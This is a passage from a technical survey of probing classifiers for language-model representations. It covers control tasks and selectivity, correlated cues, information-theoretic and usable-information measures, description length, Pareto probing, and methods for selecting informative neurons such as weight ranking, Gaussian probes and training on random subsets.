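| MLP probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. But it does best in the comparison with an untrained model, because it learned hardly anything from that model beyond the most common tag, and always predicting that tag gives 12.6%.

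The random-tag columns explain the contradiction. Each method has the same capacity to learn whether GPT-2's weights are trained or random, yet accuracy on the random tags was 24 points lower for the MLP and 67 lower for prompting when the weights were random. This accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe. GPT-2 was never trained on the random tags, but each tag is a function of the word, and the word is easy to identify from a trained GPT-2's vectors.

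Using an untrained model does not always make it harder for a probe to memorise. Hewitt and Liang found that memorising was easier from their untrained network than from ELMo, but that network kept ELMo's trained word embeddings. Li and colleagues, by contrast, randomised the whole model and trained each probe for only one pass through the data.

Low selectivity therefore does not show that a property is absent. Wang and colleagues probed checkpoints from throughout the training of two Pythia models for how deep each word sits in its parse tree and how far it is from the word it depends on. Selectivity was negative at all 19 checkpoints because word identity was easier to read from the vectors than these properties, which depend on the rest of the sentence. But selectivity rose steadily over training while the control scores hardly moved, which is evidence that the models were learning something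 about syntax.

### Correlated cues

High selectivity can also mislead, because a probe may rely on a correlated cue, a feature of the input that tends to accompany the property. Suppose a vector records only whether a noun ends in "-s", and this matches the noun's number 95% of the time. A number probe would be 95% accurate. On a control task with two equally common random labels, it would score about 50%, because the ending is unrelated to the labels. Its selectivity would be about 45 points, much higher than that of any probe on ELMo, even though the vector recorded only spelling. Testing on new words would not expose the problem, since new plurals also end in "-s".

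Hewitt and Liang saw signs of this in ELMo. Their large MLP often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "-s" as plural, such as "Systems" in a company name. They suggest that it had combined a cue for plurals with a cue for names, which the linear probe was less able to do.

A researcher can measure such a cue by training a classifier on it directly. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether a prompt is unsafe. It also trains classifiers on only word counts, short sequences of characters or the length of the prompt, without the model's vectors. If one of these did as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy would be no evidence that the model represents safety. The comparison covers only the cues the researchers thought to include.

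### Controls in recent studies

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted control tasks to a cue other than word identity. They had two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reason step by step through 25 kinds of problem. They then copied the vector of one reasoning token into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the vector by whether that run gave the correct answer. A linear probe predicted the label from the vector, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. But vectors from early in the reasoning produced correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising a token's position in the reasoning.

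They trained two kinds of control probe. The origin control gives every vector at the same position one fixed random label, much as Hewitt and Liang gave one to each word. The within-position control takes the real labels at each position and shuffles them among the problems. This keeps the success rate at each position and destroys any other link between vector and label, so the control probe's score shows how much the cue is worth by itself:

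| Probe | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Origin control | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Within-position control | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Position alone thus did little better than blind guessing. Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for all 50 combinations of model and problem type, though only barely for Qwen on causal judgements (0.04). This measure handles the problem of cues better than ordinary selectivity does, but only for position, the cue that Mehrafarin and Konstas had identified beforehand.

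*Refit the Probe* (2026) deals with position similarly, on artificial tasks in which a model must track a changing state. The researchers gave each sequence the full series of labels from another sequence. Control probes scored what position alone would allow, about 50% on one task, while real probes scored nearly 100%.

Shuffling labels example by example is simpler but proves less. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), three-class probes were 69 to 91% accurate on real labels and 33% accurate, which is chance, on shuffled ones. This makes it unlikely that the accuracy on real labels comes from a fault in the testing procedure. But this shuffling leaves no rule connecting the training examples to the test examples, so even a probe that had memorised every word would fall to chance. Hewitt and Liang instead gave every occurrence of a word type the same label, so that memorisation could succeed.

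Controls can change a study's conclusion. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used MLP probes on vectors that steer a model towards a task, such as naming an object's colour. For one Llama model, the correct colour was among the probe's ten best guesses 82% of the time, but the control probe scored 88%. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe that learns which words are colours can score highly without telling them apart. The control matched or beat the real probe in all six models, so the paper rejected all six results.

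Control tasks fit some properties better than others. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built one for parts of speech in six languages, including Swahili, Hausa and isiXhosa. For every language except Igbo, selectivity was positive in every layer of all seven models. For names of people and places, which can span several words, they found no obvious way to assign random labels, so they compared each model with an untrained copy instead. For the topic of a news article, which is a property of the whole text, they used an untrained LSTM for comparison.

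### What a well-controlled result establishes

Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property, but the example of nouns in "-s" shows why selectivity alone cannot support that conclusion. Combining several controls gives stronger evidence. Suppose a linear probe predicts tense for verbs that were not in its training data, and does so much better than both a probe on an untrained copy of the model and a classifier given only spelling. Memorised words, the architecture and spelling then cannot account for the result, so training has given the vectors information about tense that a linear probe can read. Like any extrinsic result, this does not show how the information is arranged.

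That claim is relative to the probe and the alternatives tested. Belinkov likewise concludes that absolute claims about a representation's quality are hard to support, and that comparisons of how extractable a property is are more defensible. Some researchers reject the preference for simple probes and argue that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of the information present. Others include the length of the description a probe needs in its score.

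## Presence of information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should use the best probe they can train instead of preferring simple ones. They reason that the purpose of probing is to find out how much a representation R reveals about a property T, and that the natural measure of this is the mutual information I(T;R). Any probe gives a lower bound on I(T;R), so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out words gives the tightest bound, however complex it is. If a linear probe gives a bound of 0.3 bits and an MLP gives 0.5, the linear probe underestimates the mutual information by at least 0.2 bits.

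Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy". A probe that learns the task learns how the labels depend on the vectors, and any such dependence means that the vectors contain information about the labels. In this statistical sense, even an arbitrary serial number for a word is informative about its part of speech, because it identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since people memorise much of their vocabulary.

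### As much information as the sentence

This definition of probing has an awkward consequence. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that no calculation on X can add information about T:

I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

BERT computes its vectors from a sentence S by a fixed calculation, so the vectors cannot hold more information about T than S does. Pimentel and colleagues then assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences, or for two positions in a sentence. In principle, someone could then list every sentence with its vectors and use the list to get from the vectors back to the sentence. This lookup, BERT⁻¹, is also a function, so the inequality applies again:

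I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S)

The two ends of the inequality are equal, so the quantity between them equals both. This means BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about any property as the sentence itself, which a researcher knows before running an experiment. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, under their own definition, looking for syntax in these vectors is "nonsensical".

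Encryption satisfies the same premises. Suppose a program encrypts every sentence with one fixed key. Different sentences give different ciphertexts, so the ciphertext holds as much information about the verb's tense as the original, but it is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler case, in which each sentence is represented by its own integer. The integer has the same mutual information with every property as BERT's vectors do.

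Pimentel and colleagues consider their assumption mild, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many real vectors. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of it for left-to-right transformers such as GPT-2 and Llama. For any two different prompts, the distance between the final vectors is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. Some choice of weights gives the two prompts different vectors, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that gradient descent never moves randomly initialised weights into the set where the distance is zero.

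They compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer. They also built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the vectors at one layer by trying possible tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 without error. But the proof assumes exact real numbers. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 or Qwen models at full precision or with vectors rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number with vectors rounded to 4 bits.

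The theorem also covers models with random weights. The representations of a trained model and an untrained copy therefore have the same mutual information with every property, so the large differences between their probing scores must come from something other than the amount of information.

### BERT against word vectors in 11 languages

Pimentel and colleagues tested multilingual BERT on parts of speech, using the strongest probes they could find. For each estimate they trained 50 MLPs of different sizes and kept the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy. They compared BERT with two representations that ignore context: fastText vectors, and a separate vector for each word that the probe learned from scratch. Four of the 11 languages show the range of results, given here as the uncertainty that remained about a word's part of speech:

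| Language | BERT | fastText | Learned word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.33 bits | 0.60 bits | 1.15 bits |
| English | 0.23 bits | 0.39 bits | 0.64 bits |
| Basque | 0.36 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.80 bits |
| Turkish | 0.36 bits | 0.23 bits | 0.88 bits |

On part-of-speech labels, BERT beat fastText in only five of the 11 languages, and by less than 9% of the label's entropy. On dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, BERT beat fastText in every language, but the largest gain was 12%, in English, and in five languages it was under 5%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a word's identity supplies most of the information needed to predict its part of speech, which makes the task a poor test of contextual vectors.

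Even where BERT loses to fastText, it must hold at least as much information, because its vector identifies the word and the word determines the fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to probes that had too little data to approximate the true probabilities. The last two columns compare two kinds of word vector that both identify the word and nothing else, yet in Basque fastText left 0.29 bits of uncertainty and vectors learned from scratch left 0.80. Because fastText uses spelling, a probe can generalise from one word to similar ones, while a vector learned from scratch reveals nothing about a word missing from the training data. Even with the strongest available probes, the experiment therefore measured how easily a probe could extract the information.

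### A single coordinate

The assumption behind the theorem extends to single neurons, a consequence that Pimentel and colleagues do not draw. A single real-valued coordinate also has uncountably many possible values, so there is no more reason to expect collisions in one coordinate than in the whole vector. Generically, each neuron would take a different value for every word in every sentence. A lookup from that value to the sentence would then exist, so each neuron alone would hold as much information about tense as the full vector.

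In the made-up representation A from earlier, only the first coordinate was informative about tense. Suppose we add to each coordinate a tiny amount, in the tenth decimal place, that is unique to the sentence. The second coordinate still looks like a coin flip, but it now identifies the sentence and therefore the tense. The same change to representation B, which spread tense over three coordinates, gives the same result. All subsets of coordinates in both representations now have equal mutual information with tense, so mutual information can no longer distinguish focal from dispersed information.

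Real models round their numbers, so a 16-bit coordinate has at most 65,536 values and cannot distinguish all sentences. But that limit depends on the precision of the arithmetic and is unrelated to where a model represents tense.

If this inference is right, intrinsic results are as relative to the probe as extrinsic ones. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues choose neurons by how well a probe predicts held-out labels from them, so a finding that two neurons are enough for tense applies only to that kind of probe. The probe also affects estimates of mutual information. Adding a neuron can never reduce the true value, but Stańczak and colleagues found that estimates from the earlier Gaussian probe sometimes fell as they added neurons, because the probe's model of the vectors got worse.

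### Information usable by a given reader

Pimentel and colleagues accepted that BERT might make syntax easier to extract, and asked for a rigorous definition of ease. *Conditional probing* rejects their premise that probing aims to estimate mutual information, which places no limit on the computation used to extract information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) likewise treats information content and ease of extraction as "different objects".

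Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the reader to a set V of allowed prediction functions, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest cross-entropy that any function in V can reach:

H_V(T|R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[R](T)

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

H_V(T) is the same quantity for a reader who cannot see R. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information.

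In the earlier coin-flip example, tense depends only on whether two coordinates are equal, and together they hold 1 bit about it. But the best linear probe, judged by cross-entropy, gives every verb a 50% chance of being past, so the information usable by a linear probe is 0 bits. If the next layer computes whether the coordinates are equal and stores the answer in a third one, usable information rises to 1 bit while mutual information stays the same. Computation can therefore create usable information, much as decryption makes a message readable, so usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality. It is also easier to estimate than mutual information. For families of probes with limited complexity, Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the estimation error that typically shrink with the square root of the number of examples.

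*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) applies the idea to a model that generates human movement. At each step, the model's last layer produces an estimate of the finished movement. A linear probe on that layer predicted the finished movement's balance better than a calculation from the estimate did, even though all the estimate's information about balance had passed through the layer. Mutual information cannot explain the probe's advantage as an effect of further processing, but usable information can depend on the form in which a reader gets the data. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the measure to compare representations, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a related measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from a dataset.

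Logic puzzles most clearly separate the presence of information from the ease of extracting it. The text of a puzzle determines its solution, so the vectors for that text contain the solution even in an untrained model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, used nearly linear probes on the vectors that models compute before they write any reasoning. On easy true-or-false puzzles, the probes were 80.7% accurate for a pretrained model and 51.2% accurate for a randomly initialised one, where guessing would give 50%. Probing accuracy could rise as reasoning models worked through a problem, although their written reasoning added no mutual information with the solution.

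Zhang and colleagues conclude from the random model's low scores that their probes cannot solve such tasks by themselves. But in their own results, probes on the random model scored 57.2% on easy multiple-choice problems from MuseD, a deduction task, where guessing would score 25%.

### What a representation adds to a baseline

Researchers often subtract a baseline's score from a representation's score. The difference can mislead when the baseline and the representation contain different parts of the information. Suppose a vector records a word's part of speech only when the word is used unusually, as when "run" is a noun. Most words are used in their usual way, so the vector would score below a simple word embedding. The difference would be negative even though the vector contains information the embedding lacks.

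Conditional probing gives the probe the baseline B together with the representation R, and compares it with a probe that has only B:

I_V(R→T | B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B,R)

Probing R together with the baseline B measures what R adds to B without penalizing R for information it lacks. If B is a function of R, as a word's identity is, including B would not change the true mutual information, because R already contains B. But including B matters for a linear probe, which may be unable to recover the word from R.

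Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to revisit the ranking of ELMo's layers, with the word embeddings as the baseline. For coarse parts of speech, subtracting the baseline's score gave 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. So much of layer 1's apparent advantage came from easier access to the word, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. But layer 1 stayed slightly ahead, whereas selectivity had ranked layer 2 first. In RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the upper layers, but conditioning showed that the decay affected only information the word embeddings already provided. Conditioning did not change the results for named entities or sentiment.

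### Description length

Usable information assumes a reader with enough data to find the best function in V, so it does not reflect how many examples the reader needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include this cost. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors but only Alice has the labels, which she must send in as few bits as possible. They agree on a probe design and a training procedure, and then use an online code:

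1. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block, at a cost of −log₂ p bits for a label with probability p.
4. They repeat the last two steps until Bob has every label.

If t₁ is the size of the first block, the total length is

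L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | vector, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

where the sum runs over every label after the first block. Suppose there are 1,000 verbs in two equally common tenses, and the probes on two invented representations have these costs:

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Easy representation | Hard representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
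| 101–200 | 100 labels | 100 × 0.3 = 30 bits | 100 × 0.9 = 90 bits |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 200 × 0.2 = 40 bits | 200 × 0.6 = 120 bits |
| 401–1,000 | 400 labels | 600 × 0.2 = 120 bits | 600 × 0.2 = 120 bits |
| **Total** | | **290 bits** | **430 bits** |

The final probes are equally good, at 0.2 bits per label. Encoding the labels with the hard representation takes 140 more bits because its probe needed more examples to reach that rate. Without any probe, encoding the labels would take 1,000 bits.

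Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a large MLP, which had been poor at separating real tags from random ones:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

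On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate for random tags than for real ones, but it needed a much longer code to learn them. The code was shorter for real tags in all ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried, while accuracy ranked random tags above real ones in eight. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 also changed with the random seed, whereas the code was consistently shorter for layer 1. When they replaced ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones, accuracy for parts of speech on layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code grew from 192 to 294 kbit.

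A second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send both the probe's weights and the labels. It gave similar results, with 85 kbit for real tags on layer 1 and 470 kbit for random ones. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues point out in their work on Pareto probing that this code's length depends on which weights the researcher assumes in advance are likely. The online code avoids that choice, but its length depends on the learning algorithm, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes. It also depends on the amount of data and where the blocks begin.

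Recent papers still use online codes. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies them to phonological features in models of word inflection. To compare languages with different amounts of data, it divides the length of a code without a probe by the length of the online code. In the worked example, this compression score would be 3.4 for the easy representation and 2.3 for the hard one. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines an online code with a control task to probe a time-series model.

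### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity alone is enough to choose a probe. A perfect probe measures only what the sentence contains. If researchers allow only very simple probes, the best representation for parts of speech is one that just identifies the word, since a simple probe can use little else. Pimentel and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against complexity and keep the probes that no other probe beats on both, a set known as the Pareto frontier. The area under the frontier summarises probe accuracy on a representation across all levels of complexity.

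For linear probes, one of their complexity measures is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the weight matrix W, which roughly measures the matrix's size. They trained probes to minimise

−Σ log p(t|h) + λ‖W‖*

with different values of λ, where a larger λ forces a simpler probe. For MLPs, they measured complexity by training the same design on shuffled labels and recording how many it could memorise.

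In part-of-speech tagging for Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and plain word identity beat BERT at every level of the nuclear norm. Context can help little with this task, as the high scores of simple lookup tables had already suggested. BERT did better on full dependency parsing, in which the probe must recover a sentence's whole tree. In English the area was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText, and BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, though not in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27). Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues conclude that probing needs harder tasks. They also stress that the choice of complexity measure affects how much structure a researcher finds.

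The problem with probes also arises when researchers test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm by mapping the network's vectors to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that sufficiently complex maps achieve a near-perfect match even for networks that cannot perform the task.

### Information after a given number of examples

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revised the 2020 argument. Mutual information, they point out, assumes that the reader already knows the true probabilities. Their reader starts with prior beliefs and updates them on a dataset d_N of N labelled examples:

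I_θ(R→T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

Both terms are cross-entropies, which score the reader's updated beliefs against the true distribution. In the example above, the easy representation would supply about 0.7 bits after 100 labels and the hard one 0.1, but both would supply 0.8 after 400. Description length adds up the losses along this learning curve, so it keeps growing with the dataset. Bayesian mutual information is the curve's value at a single dataset size. With unlimited data, it approaches the usable information of the probe family, or the true mutual information if the family includes the true probabilities.

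Bayesian mutual information can be negative, because a probe trained on few examples may learn false patterns. For dependency labels in English, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT all made predictions worse than using no vector when data was very scarce, while fastText helped. With more data, ALBERT provided the most information in English. Pimentel and Cotterell dispute the call for harder probing tasks, since even parts of speech are hard to learn from a handful of examples.

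### Choosing an observer

Each measure replaces the unlimited reader of information theory with a more specific one:

| Measure | What the researcher must fix | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Nothing | All the information present |
| Usable information | A family of functions | The best prediction within the family |
| Conditional probing | A family and a baseline | What the representation adds to the baseline |
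| Description length | Probe design, training procedure, data blocks | The total cost of the labels, including learning |
| Pareto probing | A measure of complexity | Accuracy at each level of complexity |
| Bayesian mutual information | Prior beliefs and a number of examples | Information available after those examples |

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a field still divided over whether to use minimal probes or the most expressive ones available.

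For intrinsic probing, fixing an observer restores the difference between focal and dispersed information. A linear probe with bounded weights cannot use a pattern in the tenth decimal place, so for that observer representation A is focal and B is dispersed, as before. Another observer may rank the same neurons differently. Suppose two neurons determine tense only jointly, as in the coin-flip example, and a third has a weak linear correlation with tense. A linear probe could extract no information from the pair and would select the third neuron, while an MLP with enough data would select the pair.

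## Methods for finding the informative dimensions

An intrinsic study has to choose which neurons the probe sees. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues treat this choice as an optimisation problem, which they call dimension selection. The researcher sets a number k and looks for the k neurons from which a probe best predicts the labels of held-out words:

C* = argmax Σ log p_θ(t | h_C), over all subsets C of D with |C| = k

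D is the full set of neurons, and h_C is the vector restricted to the coordinates in C. The probe has parameters θ and assigns probability p_θ(t | h_C) to the correct label t. The sum runs over the held-out words, and argmax selects the subset C that maximizes it. Since the entropy of the label does not depend on C, the same subset also gives the highest estimate of mutual information. Researchers can replace the log-likelihood with another score, such as accuracy.

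Solving the problem for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on shows how the information grows with the number of neurons. The property is focal for that probe if the information rises steeply and then levels off, and dispersed if it rises slowly.

### The cost of the search

BERT's 768 neurons have 2^768 subsets, or about 10^231. Limiting the search to subsets of k = 50 neurons still leaves about 10^79, and in general each subset needs its own probe. Finding the most informative subset is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

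Greedy search is an approximation that needs far fewer probes. The researcher trains a probe on each neuron alone and keeps the best neuron, then tries each of the other 767 with it, keeps the best pair, and continues adding one neuron at a time. Reaching 50 neurons takes 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes. Stańczak and colleagues give 37,893, which is the total for 51 neurons. With retraining at every step, their search took several hours on a graphics card for one attribute in one language, while faster methods took minutes or seconds.

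Researchers can avoid retraining a probe for each subset of neurons in two ways. They can train one probe that can score any subset, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call a decomposable probe. Or they can give each neuron a single score and take the k highest-scoring neurons, without searching over subsets.

Greedy search also needs more than one set of held-out words. The best of 768 candidates scores highest partly by chance, so the score used to select it is too optimistic. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore select neurons on the validation data and report results on separate test data.

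### Ranking neurons by probe weights

Dalvi and colleagues take their scores from the weights of a linear probe. They train a logistic regression on the whole vector to minimise

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(t | h) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

and then sort the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. The first term is the usual prediction loss. The other two penalise large weights, a combination known as the elastic net. The λ₁ term (L1) pushes many weights to exactly zero, which singles out a few neurons. The λ₂ term (L2) makes all weights smaller but rarely zero, and it spreads weight across correlated neurons. If two neurons are identical and need a total weight of 2, the L1 penalty is the same however they divide it. The L2 penalty is 4 if one neuron has all the weight and 2 if they share it equally, so the elastic net favours equal shares.

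The ranking depends on the two penalties. For English parts of speech, the probe was 94.0% accurate with no penalty. Setting λ₂ to 0.01 lowered this to 91.3%, while setting λ₁ to 0.01 lowered it to 47.7%. Dalvi and colleagues chose 0.00001 for both, which gave 93.4%. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, found such manual choices error-prone and replaced them with an automatic search. For each pair of penalties, they compute

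S = 0.5 (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 (A_none − A_λ)

A_top is the probe's accuracy when all neurons outside the top fifth of the ranking are set to zero, and A_bottom is the same for the bottom fifth. A_none is the accuracy of a probe trained without penalties, and A_λ is the accuracy of one trained with the penalties under test. The best pair of penalties therefore separates important from unimportant neurons without losing much accuracy.

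A probe for an attribute with several labels has one set of weights for each label, and the researcher has to merge them into one ranking of neurons. Dalvi and colleagues start with the highest-weighted neurons that together make up a small share of each label's total weight, then add more neurons as they gradually raise that share. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, observed that this procedure gives every label an equal number of places in the ranking. If label A has ten important neurons and label B has two, the first ten places go to five neurons for each label, and three of B's five are unimportant. They instead averaged each neuron's absolute weights across labels, which worked better in early experiments.

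Durrani and colleagues decide how many neurons to keep by adding 1% of the network at a time and retraining the probe until its accuracy is within half a point of that of a probe trained on all neurons. Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 study of grammaticality, select neurons with the L1 penalty alone. They join the vectors from all layers and adjust the penalty until the desired percentage of weights is nonzero. They then train a new probe with an L2 penalty on the remaining neurons.

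Weight ranking takes little compute because it needs only one probe, but a weight describes a neuron's role alongside all the others, which may differ from its value in a small set. For example, one neuron might hold tense plus some noise, and a second only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only tense, so the probe gives them weights of equal size and opposite sign. The two neurons then rank equally, although the second is useless by itself.

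Correlation between neurons, known as collinearity, also distorts the ranking. Suppose one neuron should get a weight of 2 and an unrelated neuron on the same scale should get 0.6. If the vector contains four copies of the first neuron, the L2 penalty gives each copy a weight of 0.5, so the less useful neuron ranks first.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use a variant called adaptive thresholding, which drops the lowest-weighted neurons in stages and retrains the probe after each stage. In the example, dropping one copy raises the weights of the other three to about 0.67 each, above that of the unrelated neuron. If the researcher keeps dropping one neuron at a time, the last one left is a copy of the first neuron, which is the right answer for k = 1. But the unrelated neuron is dropped before the spare copies, so for k = 2 the method selects two copies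 of the same neuron. Plain weight ranking gives the right answer for k = 2 but the wrong one for k = 1.

### The Gaussian probe

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues designed their probe so that greedy search would need no retraining. It models the vectors given each label, assuming they follow a Gaussian distribution, whereas most probes model the label given the vector. For tense, the probe fits one Gaussian to the past-tense vectors and another to the present-tense vectors. Each Gaussian has a mean μ_t, which is the average vector, and a covariance matrix Σ_t, which describes how much each neuron varies and how each pair of neurons varies together.

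Bayes' rule turns these distributions into a prediction:

p(t | h) = p(t) N(h; μ_t, Σ_t) / Σ_t′ p(t′) N(h; μ_t′, Σ_t′)

Here p(t) is how common the value is, and the sum in the denominator runs over all values of the attribute. N is the Gaussian density, which satisfies

log N(h; μ, Σ) = −½ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) − ½ log det(2πΣ)

The first part of this expression measures how far h lies from the mean, relative to the spread of the cloud. For a single neuron, it is minus half the square of the number of standard deviations between h and the mean. Suppose the neuron averages 1 for past-tense verbs and −1 for present-tense ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each, and the tenses are equally common. A verb with a value of 0.5 is half a standard deviation from the past mean and one and a half from the present mean, so the probe gives past tense a probability of 73%.

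To score a subset of neurons, the researcher deletes the entries for all other neurons from the mean, and the matching rows and columns from the covariance matrix. Suppose a Gaussian over three neurons has

μ = (1, 0, 2)

Σ = [1, 0.5, 0.2; 0.5, 2, 0; 0.2, 0, 1]

with semicolons between the rows. For neurons 1 and 3, the parameters are μ = (1, 2) and Σ = [1, 0.2; 0.2, 1]. This is exact, because any subset of jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian with these parameters. One round of training therefore provides a probe for all 2^768 subsets. Greedy search still has to score thousands of them, but each score needs only a small matrix calculation.

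For BERT, the probe needs 768 means and 295,296 distinct variances and covariances for each value of an attribute. If a value has fewer training words than there are neurons, the covariance matrix estimated directly from the data has no inverse, and the formula above does not work. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore add a Gaussian–inverse-Wishart prior, a starting belief about the mean and covariance that they combine with the data. They base the prior on the variances observed in the data, with no correlations between neurons. They then use the single most probable set of parameters.

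Because each value has its own covariance matrix, the boundary between two values can be a curve, such as an ellipse or a hyperbola, which a linear probe cannot represent. But neuron activations may not follow a Gaussian distribution. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show two fastText dimensions that are informative about number in Portuguese but do not look jointly Gaussian. Their probe did not rank this pair highly, and they found it only by fitting a different distribution. Antverg and Belinkov see this as a general weakness of choosing neurons by performance, because adding an informative neuron is unlikely to raise the score if the probe models it badly, so the search passes over it.

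Adding neurons can lower the estimate of mutual information when the probe fits poorly. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues account for this in two ways. They keep adding neurons until they reach 50, even if the log-likelihood drops, because a noisy neuron can lower the log-likelihood while raising accuracy. For any set of neurons, they report the highest estimate the probe achieved on any subset.

### Training on random subsets

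A researcher can also use a linear probe to score any subset of neurons by setting the others to zero, but the probe's weights were trained on complete vectors and may suit a small subset badly. Dalvi and colleagues measured this effect with a probe for English parts of speech in a translation model. The probe was 93.5% accurate with all neurons and 69.8% accurate when they zeroed all but the top 10%. A new probe trained on the same 10% reached 89.1%, so most of the drop came from weights that did not suit the subset.

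Stańczak and colleagues prepare the probe for missing neurons during training. They treat the subset C as a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity that the model averages over:

p_θ(t | h) = Σ_C p_θ(t | C, h) p(C)

The prior p(C) gives every subset the same probability. Since the sum has 2^768 terms, nobody can compute it, and training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm instead:

log Σ_C p_θ(t, C | h) ≥ E_q[log p_θ(t, C | h)] + H(q)

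Here q is a second distribution over subsets, which training also adjusts, E_q is the average over subsets drawn from q, and H(q) is the entropy of q. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The two sides are equal when q matches the true distribution over subsets given the word and its label.

Each training step goes as follows:

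1. Draw five subsets from q.
2. For each subset, set all other neurons to zero and let the probe predict the label.
3. Adjust θ so that the correct labels become more probable.
4. Adjust q so that subsets which led to good predictions become more likely. The entropy term works against this, and keeps q from settling on a few subsets.

This resembles dropout on the probe's input, except that training also adjusts how often each neuron is kept. Training produces one set of parameters that works tolerably for any subset of neurons, so greedy search can run without retraining. The method works for any probe that gradient descent can train. Stańczak and colleagues used a linear probe in their main experiments and also tried MLPs on selected attributes. With 50 neurons, adding one hidden layer raised the average NMI from 0.21 to 0.26, and a second layer added almost nothing.

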